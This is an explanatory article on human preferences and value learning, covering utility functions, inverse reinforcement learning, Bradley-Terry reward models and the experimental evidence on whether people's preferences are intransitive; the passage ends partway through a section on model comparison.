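# Intransitive, time-inconsistent and hard-to-encode human preferences, and what they mean for value learning

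## Preferences, utility functions and learning values from choices

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, for example, will usually pick tea when both are on offer. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study preferences to predict choices or to judge which outcomes leave people better off. Computer scientists also use them in value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, so that nobody has to specify it by hand. Most value learning methods store the result as a function that gives each option a number.

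This approach dominates research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 frequently cited alignment papers and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for human values and 87% relied on maximising a utility function. They built their sample outward from four well-known papers, most of them about learning from human feedback, so these percentages probably overstate how common the approach is across the field. Still, much of the research assumes that one set of numbers can represent what a person wants. Whether such numbers exist depends on the pattern of the person's preferences.

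### When a utility function exists

A person's preference relation records how they compare every pair of options in a finite set. To allow for ties, theorists usually phrase each entry as "A is at least as good as B". The relation is complete if, for any two options, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. If they find each at least as good as the other, they are indifferent. The relation is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. It follows that a person with such a relation who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

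A utility function u gives each option a number, so that u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive. When it is, one such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. For someone who likes tea best, is indifferent between coffee and juice, and likes water least, tea gets 4, coffee and juice get 3 each, and water gets 1.

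The same count works for any complete and transitive relation. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option counted for B, so A's count cannot be lower. If the person strictly prefers A, then A's count includes A itself and B's does not, so A's count is higher. Completeness rules out pairs that the person cannot rank but the counts would still order. Conversely, any relation that numbers can represent is complete and transitive, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

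Now suppose the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent this preference cycle, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. The counting method gives each option a score of 2, even though the person isn't indifferent between any of them.

Preferences can also be incomplete. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good. A utility function cannot represent this because it assigns each option a number, so one option must rank higher or both must rank equally.

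### Ranking and strength

The scores 4, 3, 3 and 1 carry no information beyond the order of the drinks. The numbers 100, 7, 7 and −2, or any others in the same order, would represent the same preferences equally well. Economists call a utility function of this kind ordinal. The sizes of the gaps between its scores have no meaning, so the first set of scores does not show that the preference for juice over water is twice as strong as the preference for tea over juice.

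In a cardinal utility function, the differences between utilities are meaningful, so finding one takes more information than a ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that choices between gambles can provide that information. Their theorem keeps completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles, and adds two conditions. Continuity requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they are indifferent between getting B for certain and some gamble between A and C. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the person prefers. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Their choices determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary.

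We can measure the drinks by setting the utility of tea at 1 and water at 0, then finding the gamble between tea and water that the person considers as good as getting coffee for sure. If that gamble has a 70% chance of tea, coffee has a utility of 0.7, and the gap from water to coffee is a little over twice the gap from coffee to tea. "Strength" has a narrow meaning here because it is inferred entirely from the risks a person will take. Economists have long disagreed about whether such numbers also measure welfare or can be compared between people.

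Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* describes the theorem as the theoretical justification for AI designers to turn preferences into reward functions. This justification applies only to people whose preferences meet the theorem's conditions.

### Reading preferences off choices

Economists rarely ask people to state all their preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases. If a shopper could have afforded either of two baskets of goods and bought the first, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. This method depends heavily on transitivity. Sydney Afriat later proved that a well-behaved utility function can explain a finite record of purchases exactly when the record contains no cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference.

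Inferring preferences from choices, known as revealed preference, requires information and assumptions that the choice data don't supply. The observer has to know which alternatives a shopper considered, because someone who buys an orange may never have thought about the apples. The observer must also assume that the shopper's tastes stayed the same between purchases. Otherwise, two purchases that seem to conflict may only show that those tastes changed.

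A person shown the same pair twice may also choose differently each time, and a group will rarely be unanimous. In *CurmElo*, Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis (2021) showed 400 online workers 50 random pairs each from a set of 1,000 invented five-letter words, such as "camaz" and "piqez", and asked which name they preferred. The researchers then rated the words and sorted them into fifths. Words in the top fifth were chosen over words in the bottom fifth 81% of the time, and over words in the second fifth 62% of the time.

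For data like these, theorists replace "prefers A to B" with "chooses A over B at least half the time", so transitivity becomes a condition on probabilities. If A is chosen over B and B over C, each at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires that A also be chosen over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A be chosen over C at least as often as the larger of the first two rates.

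Sankaran and colleagues found that 36% of the five-letter words broke the weak condition by winning at least half their comparisons against a higher-rated fifth of the words while losing most against a lower-rated fifth. But each word had only about 40 comparisons, or roughly eight against each fifth, so chance alone will produce many apparent breaks. The data also pool hundreds of people's choices, so they cannot show whether any single worker was inconsistent.

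### Inferring a reward function from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning, one main form of value learning, uses a person's behaviour in a task. The formal model of the task consists of the states the world can be in and the actions available in each. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance, and a reward function assigns a number to each such step. A policy specifies what the person does in each state, or the probability of each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward under a known reward function, usually with a discount function that gives later rewards less weight. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy, or a sample of actions, and searches for the reward function behind it.

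Behaviour alone rarely determines a person's reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out every reward function consistent with it. A great many functions qualify, always including the one that gives zero reward everywhere, since it makes every policy equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested the function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, though nothing in the person's behaviour supports it.

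People are also not optimal, so the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule by which a reward function produces actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the models in common use: perfect optimality, and two versions of optimality with noise. The best known of the noisy models is Boltzmann rationality. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The model sets the probability of each action at

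P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but every action has some chance. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect optimality.

Suppose a commuter can walk to work through a park or along a main road, and takes the park on 90% of mornings. The odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in Q must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The observations determine only this product. The same record could come from a commuter who strongly prefers the park but chooses carelessly, or from one who slightly prefers it and chooses with great care. To estimate the size of the preference, an analyst must assume a value for β.

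*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) used this exponential rule to replace the single best guess with a probability distribution over reward functions. The method multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one. Reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well therefore all remain candidates. In tests on random tasks with between 10 and 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. However, the demonstrators were simulated programs, one of which had almost learned the best policy while the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The results are therefore encouraging about mildly imperfect maximisers but provide little evidence about people.

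### Fitting scores to comparisons

In the other main form of value learning, people compare finished pieces of work. This suits tasks with no correct answer to check against. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots. A reader can still choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people make many such choices between a language model's responses. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score responses in a way that fits those choices, and train the language model to produce responses that score well.

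The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the model sets the probability that a person chooses A at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β fixed at 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces paired-comparison research, including current work on language models, back to Louis Thurstone in 1927. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry formula as the default objective for reward models.

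Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, and training reduces the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences in reward.

A small case can be solved by hand. Suppose people compare three responses, 84 times for each pair:

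| Pair | Times the first won | Odds | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 63 of 84 | 3 to 1 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| B against C | 56 of 84 | 2 to 1 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| A against C | 72 of 84 | 6 to 1 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 |

Set r(C) to 0. The second row then gives r(B) = 0.69, and the first gives r(A) = 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. The third row was not needed for this, so it serves as a check, and it agrees. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities as they were, which is why a reward model's raw score has no meaning by itself. (What happens when the rows conflict, as they must when the choices form a cycle, is the subject of a later section.)

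The nonsense words allow a similar check on real choices. If we convert the win rates between neighbouring fifths into score differences and add them up, we predict that the top fifth will beat the bottom fifth about 82% of the time. The observed figure was 81%. Some of that agreement is built in, because Sankaran and colleagues sorted the words with a rating method closely related to Bradley-Terry. Even so, one scale can summarise a large body of averaged choices quite well, which helps explain the model's popularity.

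The differences between scores reflect how predictably people choose, so they aren't equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, though they can be mistaken for measures of strength. If everyone slightly prefers one font to another and always chooses it, the best-fitting difference is infinite. The difference is zero when people split evenly over a grave moral question, however strongly each of them feels.

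### What the two methods assume about people

Both methods assume that there is one ranking to find. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Completeness is a less visible assumption. A person who has to pick one of two responses will pick one, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that in hard cases the choice may not reflect any preference.

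The ranking must also stay the same over time. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that their demonstrator follows a policy that does not change. Training a reward model on comparisons pooled from different days, or from the beginning and end of a long session, relies on the same assumption. Lambert objects that people's preferences change constantly, and may shift even while someone is labelling a series of examples. Smart and colleagues classed 53% of the papers they reviewed as treating values as static, but their annotators agreed with each other on that item only 51% of the time, so the figure is rough.

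Finally, the ranking must not depend on how people are asked for it. The score r(A) depends only on the response and its prompt, with no term for the wording of the instructions, the screen layout or the time allowed. Lambert cites research showing that the visual display of options affects which ones people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that people label preference datasets under particular instructions and often under time pressure.

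Both methods allow for error in people's choices, but only random error, which tends to average out as the data grow. A labeller who reliably prefers confident answers, including wrong ones, is making a systematic error, and more comparisons from that labeller will reinforce the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher.

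## How comparing options feature by feature produces cycles

Random errors can occasionally make anyone's choices look cyclic. But a person can also apply one fixed rule to every pair of options without error and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. People who follow such rules compare two options one feature at a time, so they never give either option an overall score.

### Counting features

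Suppose someone rates three options from 1 to 3 on each of three features, so that A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3), and then chooses whichever option is better on more features. A beats B on the first and third features, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third, so the choices form a cycle.

The mathematician Kenneth May tested options of this kind by asking 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) reports that 17 students chose in a cycle, all in the direction that counting features predicts. Careless answers would have produced cycles in both directions about equally often. The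 other 45 students ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. That is a strong conclusion, given that most of his students did not cycle.

Insisting on a bigger majority doesn't remove the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who accepts one option over another only if it is better on at least eleven of twelve features. Twelve options are enough to make a cycle. Give the first option the ranks 1 to 12 on the twelve features, and shift the list by one place for each new option. Every option then beats a neighbour on eleven features, all the way round. (Majority votes can cycle for the same reason, with voters in place of features, as a later section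 explains.)

### Ignoring small differences

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied a rule that can produce cycles with only two features. Under this rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, a person chooses the option that is better on the most important feature, provided the difference exceeds some threshold. Otherwise, the person decides by the next feature. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when candidates differ by only a few IQ points, the employer chooses the more experienced one.

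Tversky built five lotteries to catch people using this rule:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed each prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People can easily overlook the 15 degrees by which the black part grows between neighbouring lotteries, while still noticing the 25-cent difference in prizes.

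Take someone who ignores differences in chance of up to 2/24. They choose a over b and b over d, because each time the chances seem about equal and the prize is bigger. But a and d are 3/24 apart, so they choose d over a. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, worked out which sets of three lotteries form a cycle at each threshold. With the two extremes added, the pattern is:

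| Largest difference in chance that the person ignores | Sets of three that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1/24 | abc, bcd, cde |
| 2/24 | abd, acd, ace, bce, bde |
| 3/24 | abe, ace, ade |
| 4/24 | none |

A person's choices are transitive if they notice every difference in the chance of winning, and so always take the better chance, or if they notice none, and so always take the bigger prize. Cycles appear only when some of the differences fall below the threshold for noticing them and others fall above it.

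Tversky thought that similar cycles happen in shops. In his example, a car buyer starts with a plain model at $2,089, then adds power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. Each extra seems small next to the price of the car, so the buyer keeps going until the car has every accessory and the bill is $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the plain car, because the extras together are not worth $504.

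### Adding up the differences

A person can also cycle without ignoring anything. In Tversky's additive difference model, the person judges how far apart two options are on each feature, decides how much each gap matters, and adds up the results. Option x is at least as good as y exactly when

φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) ≥ 0.

Here uᵢ(xᵢ) is the value of x on feature i, and the difference function φᵢ turns a gap δ on that feature into an advantage or disadvantage. Each φᵢ is continuous, rises with the gap, and satisfies φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ), so an advantage for x is an equal disadvantage for y.

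The shape of these functions determines whether there is a cycle and which way it runs. Going from B to A in the first example changes the ratings by +1, −2 and +1. If gaps count in proportion to their size, the sum is zero, and the person is indifferent between all three options. If gaps count by their square roots, the sum is 1 − 1.41 + 1 = 0.59, so A beats B, and B beats C and C beats A by the same amount. If gaps count by their squares, the sum is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, and the cycle runs the other way.

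Tversky proved exactly when the model is transitive:

- With one feature, it always is.
- With two features, it is transitive only if the two difference functions are the same apart from a change of unit, meaning φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t.
- With three or more, every difference function must be a straight line, φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ.

Straight lines rule out cycles because the sum splits into a total for x minus a total for y, which gives each option a score. The two-feature condition rules them out for a similar reason. If φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ), the sum is at least zero exactly when φ₂(tδ₁) ≥ φ₂(−δ₂). Since φ₂ is increasing, this means tδ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0, and the left side again splits into a total for x minus a total for y.

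With three features, if even one function is curved, preferences among some of the possible options must be intransitive. Counting features and the semiorder are extreme cases in which the curve becomes a step. Counting features gives every gap the same weight, while the semiorder ignores small gaps.

### Regret and the likelier winner

For gambles, the "features" can be the ways that events might turn out. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three gambles whose payouts depend on which of three equally likely events occurs:

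| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Each gamble offers the same three prizes with the same chances, so anyone who values gambles one at a time should be indifferent between them. In 1982, David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden separately proposed regret theory, in which people also care about what the rejected gamble would have paid. For each event, a person compares the two payouts and feels some regret or satisfaction. They then average these feelings, weighted by probability, and choose the gamble with the better average.

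Choosing A over B means getting $200 less in the first event and $100 more in each of the others. These are the same gaps as before in a different order. If two small gains outweigh one large regret, the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Regret theorists usually assume instead that large regrets hurt disproportionately, which reverses the cycle. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derived a form of the theory by strengthening some of the standard axioms for expected utility and dropping transitivity.

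A simpler rule is to choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula showed in 1959 that this rule can produce cycles even among independent gambles, a result now called the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, illustrate it with three investment portfolios:

- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
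- B pays $3 million for certain.
- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

A beats B whenever A pays $4 million, which has probability 2/3. B beats C whenever C pays $2 million, also with probability 2/3. C beats A if C pays $5 million, or if C pays $2 million and A pays $1 million, which has probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. A broker who earns a bonus only by picking the better performer of two therefore does best by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

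In such a cycle of three independent gambles, the smallest of the three winning chances cannot exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. When the same events decide all the payouts, that smallest chance can reach 2/3, as it does in the $100 to $300 gambles.

*On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) studies a rougher version, in which a person imagines one random outcome of each gamble and picks the gamble with the higher outcome, imagining new outcomes for every pair. Rubinstein and Segal proved that three such choices form a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. People who cycle much more often than that on the same three gambles must be using a different method to choose.

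### One function of two options

All these rules replace the difference between two scores, u(x) − u(y), with a function v(x, y) of both options. The person prefers x when v(x, y) is positive, prefers y when it is negative, and is indifferent when it is zero. The only general requirement is that v be skew-symmetric, meaning that v(x, y) = −v(y, x), so that the order of the options doesn't affect which one the person prefers.

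| Rule | v(x, y) |
|---|---|
| Separate scores | u(x) − u(y) |
| Counting features | features on which x is better, minus features on which y is better |
| Lexicographic semiorder | difference on the main feature if it exceeds the threshold, otherwise difference on the next |
| Additive difference | sum of φᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)) over the features |
| Regret | average regret or satisfaction from choosing x over y |
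| Likelier winner | chance that x pays more, minus chance that y pays more |

As the previous section showed, scoring each option separately rules out cycles because it makes v(A, B) + v(B, C) + v(C, A) zero. When someone in May's example instead counts the features on which each option wins, each term is 1 and the sum is 3.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, point out that every theory that represents a gamble by a single number implies transitivity, however complicated the calculation. That includes cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Adding random error of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes does not explain systematic cycles either. Tversky noted that such choices satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

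By contrast, v on its own rules out almost nothing. For any complete preference relation, one can set v(x, y) to 1 when the person prefers x, −1 when they prefer y, and 0 when they are indifferent. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a more useful result, proved by Wayne Shafer in 1974, that a continuous v can represent any complete, continuous and strictly convex preference over bundles of quantities, transitive or not. (Strict convexity roughly means preferring mixtures to extremes.) Peter Fishburn's version for lotteries also makes v linear in the probabilities of each lottery, which generalises expected utility. Some reward models learn a function like v directly, as a later section describes. To make predictions about people, though, a theory has to specify more about the shape of v.

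### Where each rule predicts cycles

Someone who always picks the option more likely to pay more should make the same three choices if portfolio C's top payout rises from $5 million to $50 million, because the size of the win doesn't matter to them. Someone who feels large regrets strongly could switch from B to C, which would break the cycle. In the $100 to $300 gambles, the direction of the cycle distinguishes between the same two explanations. Under both rules, that cycle should disappear if a separate draw decides each gamble's payout, because the three gambles are then interchangeable.

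If a semiorder produces the cycles, someone who ignores gaps of 1/24 should stop cycling when neighbouring gambles are 2/24 apart, and fewer of Tversky's students did show the pattern on a set with that spacing. The thresholds should also carry over from one set of gambles to another. Birnbaum and Bahra designed three sets that use the same values, each varying two of three features: the chance of winning, the higher prize and the lower prize. A person's thresholds in two of the sets then predict whether they will cycle in the third.

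The additive difference model and the semiorder can produce cycles on the same sets of Tversky's lotteries, so they are easier to tell apart by how often people choose each option. Under a semiorder, the rate of choosing the lottery with the bigger prize should change abruptly at the threshold and stay level on either side. Ranyard and colleagues use a simple additive version of the difference model, in which the rate changes gradually. Fitted to one of Tversky's participants, their model gives an 82% chance of choosing the bigger prize when the lotteries are neighbours, then 64%, 40% and 20% as they get further apart.

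Both models also imply that a feature on which two options are equal cannot affect the choice. Birnbaum and Bahra asked people to choose between a gamble that pays $100 or $0 and another that pays $35 or $25. In each gamble, 50 out of 100 tickets win the higher prize. Someone who treats prizes and chances as separate features and picks the first gamble should still pick it when only 10 tickets win the higher prize in both. Someone who maximises the average payout would switch, because the first gamble's average falls from $50 to $10 while the second's falls only from $30 to $26.

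Finally, cycles should depend on how the options are presented. Tversky expected people to compare options feature by feature when the information is arranged that way, and to score each option separately when the options appear one at a time. In his example, voters are likely to judge each candidate as a whole after hearing each one set out a full programme, but to add up the differences between candidates after hearing them answer issue by issue, which makes the voters more prone to cycles.

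## Whether people's preferences are really cyclic

The 17 students who cycled in May's marriage study all did so in the same direction, but this rules out carelessness only if every pair is equally easy to get wrong. Suppose people all rank A above B and B above C, but pick the wrong option 5% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, and 30% of the time when comparing A with C. About 27% of them will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which matches the share who cycled in May's study, and almost nobody will cycle the other way.

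May's students made each comparison only once, so his data cannot separate errors like these from a fixed rule. Later researchers asked the same people about the same pairs many times, but they disagree about what the answers show. The dispute matters for value learning because no utility function can represent preferences that really cycle, whereas someone whose ranking changes still has a utility function at any given moment, though not always the same one.

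### Tversky's eight students

Tversky started with 18 students and the five lotteries from the previous section, which run from a (a 7/24 chance of $5.00) to e (an 11/24 chance of $4.00). In a first session, he identified eight students who usually took the bigger prize when choosing between neighbouring lotteries but the better chance of winning when choosing between a and e. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times between the lotteries in each of the ten pairs, with other pairs mixed in to make their earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

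Ranyard and colleagues reproduce the results for three of the eight. One student chose as follows:

| Distance between the lotteries | How often the student took the bigger prize |
|---|---|
| 1 step | a over b 75%, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85% |
| 2 steps | a over c 70%, b over d 65%, c over e 60% |
| 3 steps | a over d 45%, b over e 40% |
| 4 steps | a over e 15% |

This student usually chose a over b and b over d, but d over a. Five of the ten possible sets of three lotteries form a cycle like this. They are the five we would expect from someone who ignores differences in probability of up to 2/24.

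Tversky concluded that five of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had compared his test statistic with the wrong distribution, because the usual one doesn't apply when a hypothesis only sets limits on the choice rates, such as "at least half". After their correction, only one student's violation was statistically significant. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober counted 110 later studies that still presented Tversky's experiment as a demonstration of intransitive or irrational choice. Ranyard and colleagues have since repeated the test with more accurate methods and found significant violations in three of the eight students, including the one Iverson and Falmagne had found.

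### Preferences that change between choices

Even a clear violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that anyone's preferences cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. The places are the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. It turns out that she always picks the place nearer to the room where she has just taught, and the room depends on the day:

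| Day | Places from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

Each of her choices follows a transitive ranking. The cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices from different days, just as a majority vote can cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive.

Researchers call this a mixture model: each choice follows a transitive ranking, but the ranking varies at random from one choice to the next. Such a model still rules out some patterns of choice. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So p(A,C) must be at least as large as the probability that the current ranking does both of those things at once, and that probability is at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

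p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

Jim's adviser is exactly at the limit, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. His friend Bob's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. Conversely, with up to five options and no ties, if choice rates satisfy every triangle inequality, some mixture can produce them.

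For Tversky's student, lotteries a, c and e give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the triangle inequality's limit of 1. The student breaks six of the 20 triangle inequalities, all slightly. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that if the student's choices came from a mixture of transitive rankings, violations at least this large would occur by chance 34% of the time. Of the eight students, one clearly broke the inequalities (p = 0.01) and another was borderline (p = 0.05).

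Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices, and found only four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. But pooling can hide cycles. Suppose a quarter of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest are spread evenly over the six possible rankings of the three options. Then 62.5% prefer A to B, 62.5% prefer B to C and 37.5% prefer A to C. The first two shares minus the third come to 0.875, which is below the limit of 1, so the pooled data pass the test.

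Regenwetter and colleagues ran a better test of their own. They recruited 18 students without screening them, and each student made 818 choices. The options were Tversky's lotteries with payouts adjusted to 2007 prices, a set of lotteries with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequalities, and did so on both sets of cash lotteries. Two violations in 54 tests is slightly fewer than we would expect by chance at the 5% level. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

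They estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations, but they based this figure on choice rates drawn at random from all those that break the inequalities. People whose preferences cycle on lotteries as closely matched as Tversky's may break the inequalities by much less than these random rates do, and the test would then miss more violations.

### Separating errors from changes of mind

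The triangle inequality also assumes that people never make mistakes. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that, because of this, the test can reject transitive preferences and pass intransitive ones. For example, someone might always rank X above Y and Y above Z, but choose the wrong option by mistake 10% of the time between X and Y or between Y and Z, and 30% of the time between X and Z. This person has a fixed, transitive ranking but chooses at the same rates as Bob's adviser, and so breaks the inequality.

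Suppose someone's preferences form a cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle another third, and the ranking X, Y, Z the rest of the time. Overall, this person chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z two-thirds of the time each. Those rates satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person's preferences are usually cyclic.

Birnbaum's solution, the true-and-error method, is to ask every question twice within a short session. If the person's preferences stay the same during the session and their two answers differ, one of them must be an error. Suppose a person prefers X to Y in a proportion p of sessions and gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. They choose X twice with probability p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e², and give two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option they prefer. So if someone gives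 different answers to 18% of the repeated questions, their error rate is 10%.

When a person compares three options two at a time, there are eight possible patterns of preference, and two of them are cycles. Birnbaum estimates how often each pattern occurs, then sets the probability of both cycles to zero and checks whether the model fits the data significantly worse.

Birnbaum tested this method on gambles that Butler and Pogrebna had designed to produce cycles in anyone who chooses whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. In one set, the gambles are a 2/3 chance of 15 (otherwise 3), a certain 10, and a 1/3 chance of 27 (otherwise 5). They follow the same pattern as the three investment portfolios in the previous section.

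In Butler and Pogrebna's original study, 100 people faced 11 such sets and made each choice twice, for prizes in pounds. Birnbaum reanalyzed the data and estimated that about 11% of the preference patterns were the cycle that the likelier-winner rule predicts, and about 18% were the opposite cycle, which strong regret could produce. Four of the 11 sets gave statistically significant evidence of cycles.

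For the new experiment, Birnbaum chose four of the sets that had produced the most cycles. The prizes were now in dollars, and the final sample was 22 students, who made each choice 60 times. For 20 of them, the most common pattern was transitive, and 13 usually preferred whichever gamble had the narrower range of prizes. But seven students showed significant evidence of choosing in cycles at least some of the time.

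One of these students followed the likelier-winner cycle about 95% of the time. Another cycled on 110 of 120 occasions with two sets, but gave the same transitive ranking on 113 of 120 occasions with the other two. A third mostly avoided that cycle at first, then always followed it in the last eight of the 30 sessions. The third student's overall choice rates satisfy the triangle inequality for all four sets, because pooling the sessions hides the change.

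Across all 22 students, about 14% of preference patterns were cycles. This estimate is for gambles that had produced cycles before, though the earlier results did not predict the details well. For the set above, Birnbaum estimates that the opposite cycle made up 51% of patterns in Butler and Pogrebna's study but 2% in the new one.

The method also depends on what counts as a session. The students completed all 30 sessions within two hours, so each lasted about four minutes, and the model treats any change of preference within a session as an error. In Birnbaum's simulations, the test for cycles still gave the right answer when preferences changed mid-session. However, three students' data deviated significantly from the model, including data from the student who cycled in the last eight sessions.

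The experiment also supports one of Birnbaum's criticisms of the mixture test, that it wrongly treats every choice as a fresh random draw from the person's rankings. For 21 of the 22 students, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart, significantly so for 15 of them. Preferences seem to drift rather than change abruptly from one choice to the next.

### Which model fits each person best

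Ranyard and colleagues compared several models of each person's choices, using Tversky's data and four replications. Some of the models, such as a simple additive difference model and a threshold model, can produce cycles, while others cannot. The comparison used Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the observed choices are under one model than under another, averaging over all the parameter settings each model allows. This averaging penalizes models that could fit almost any set of choices.

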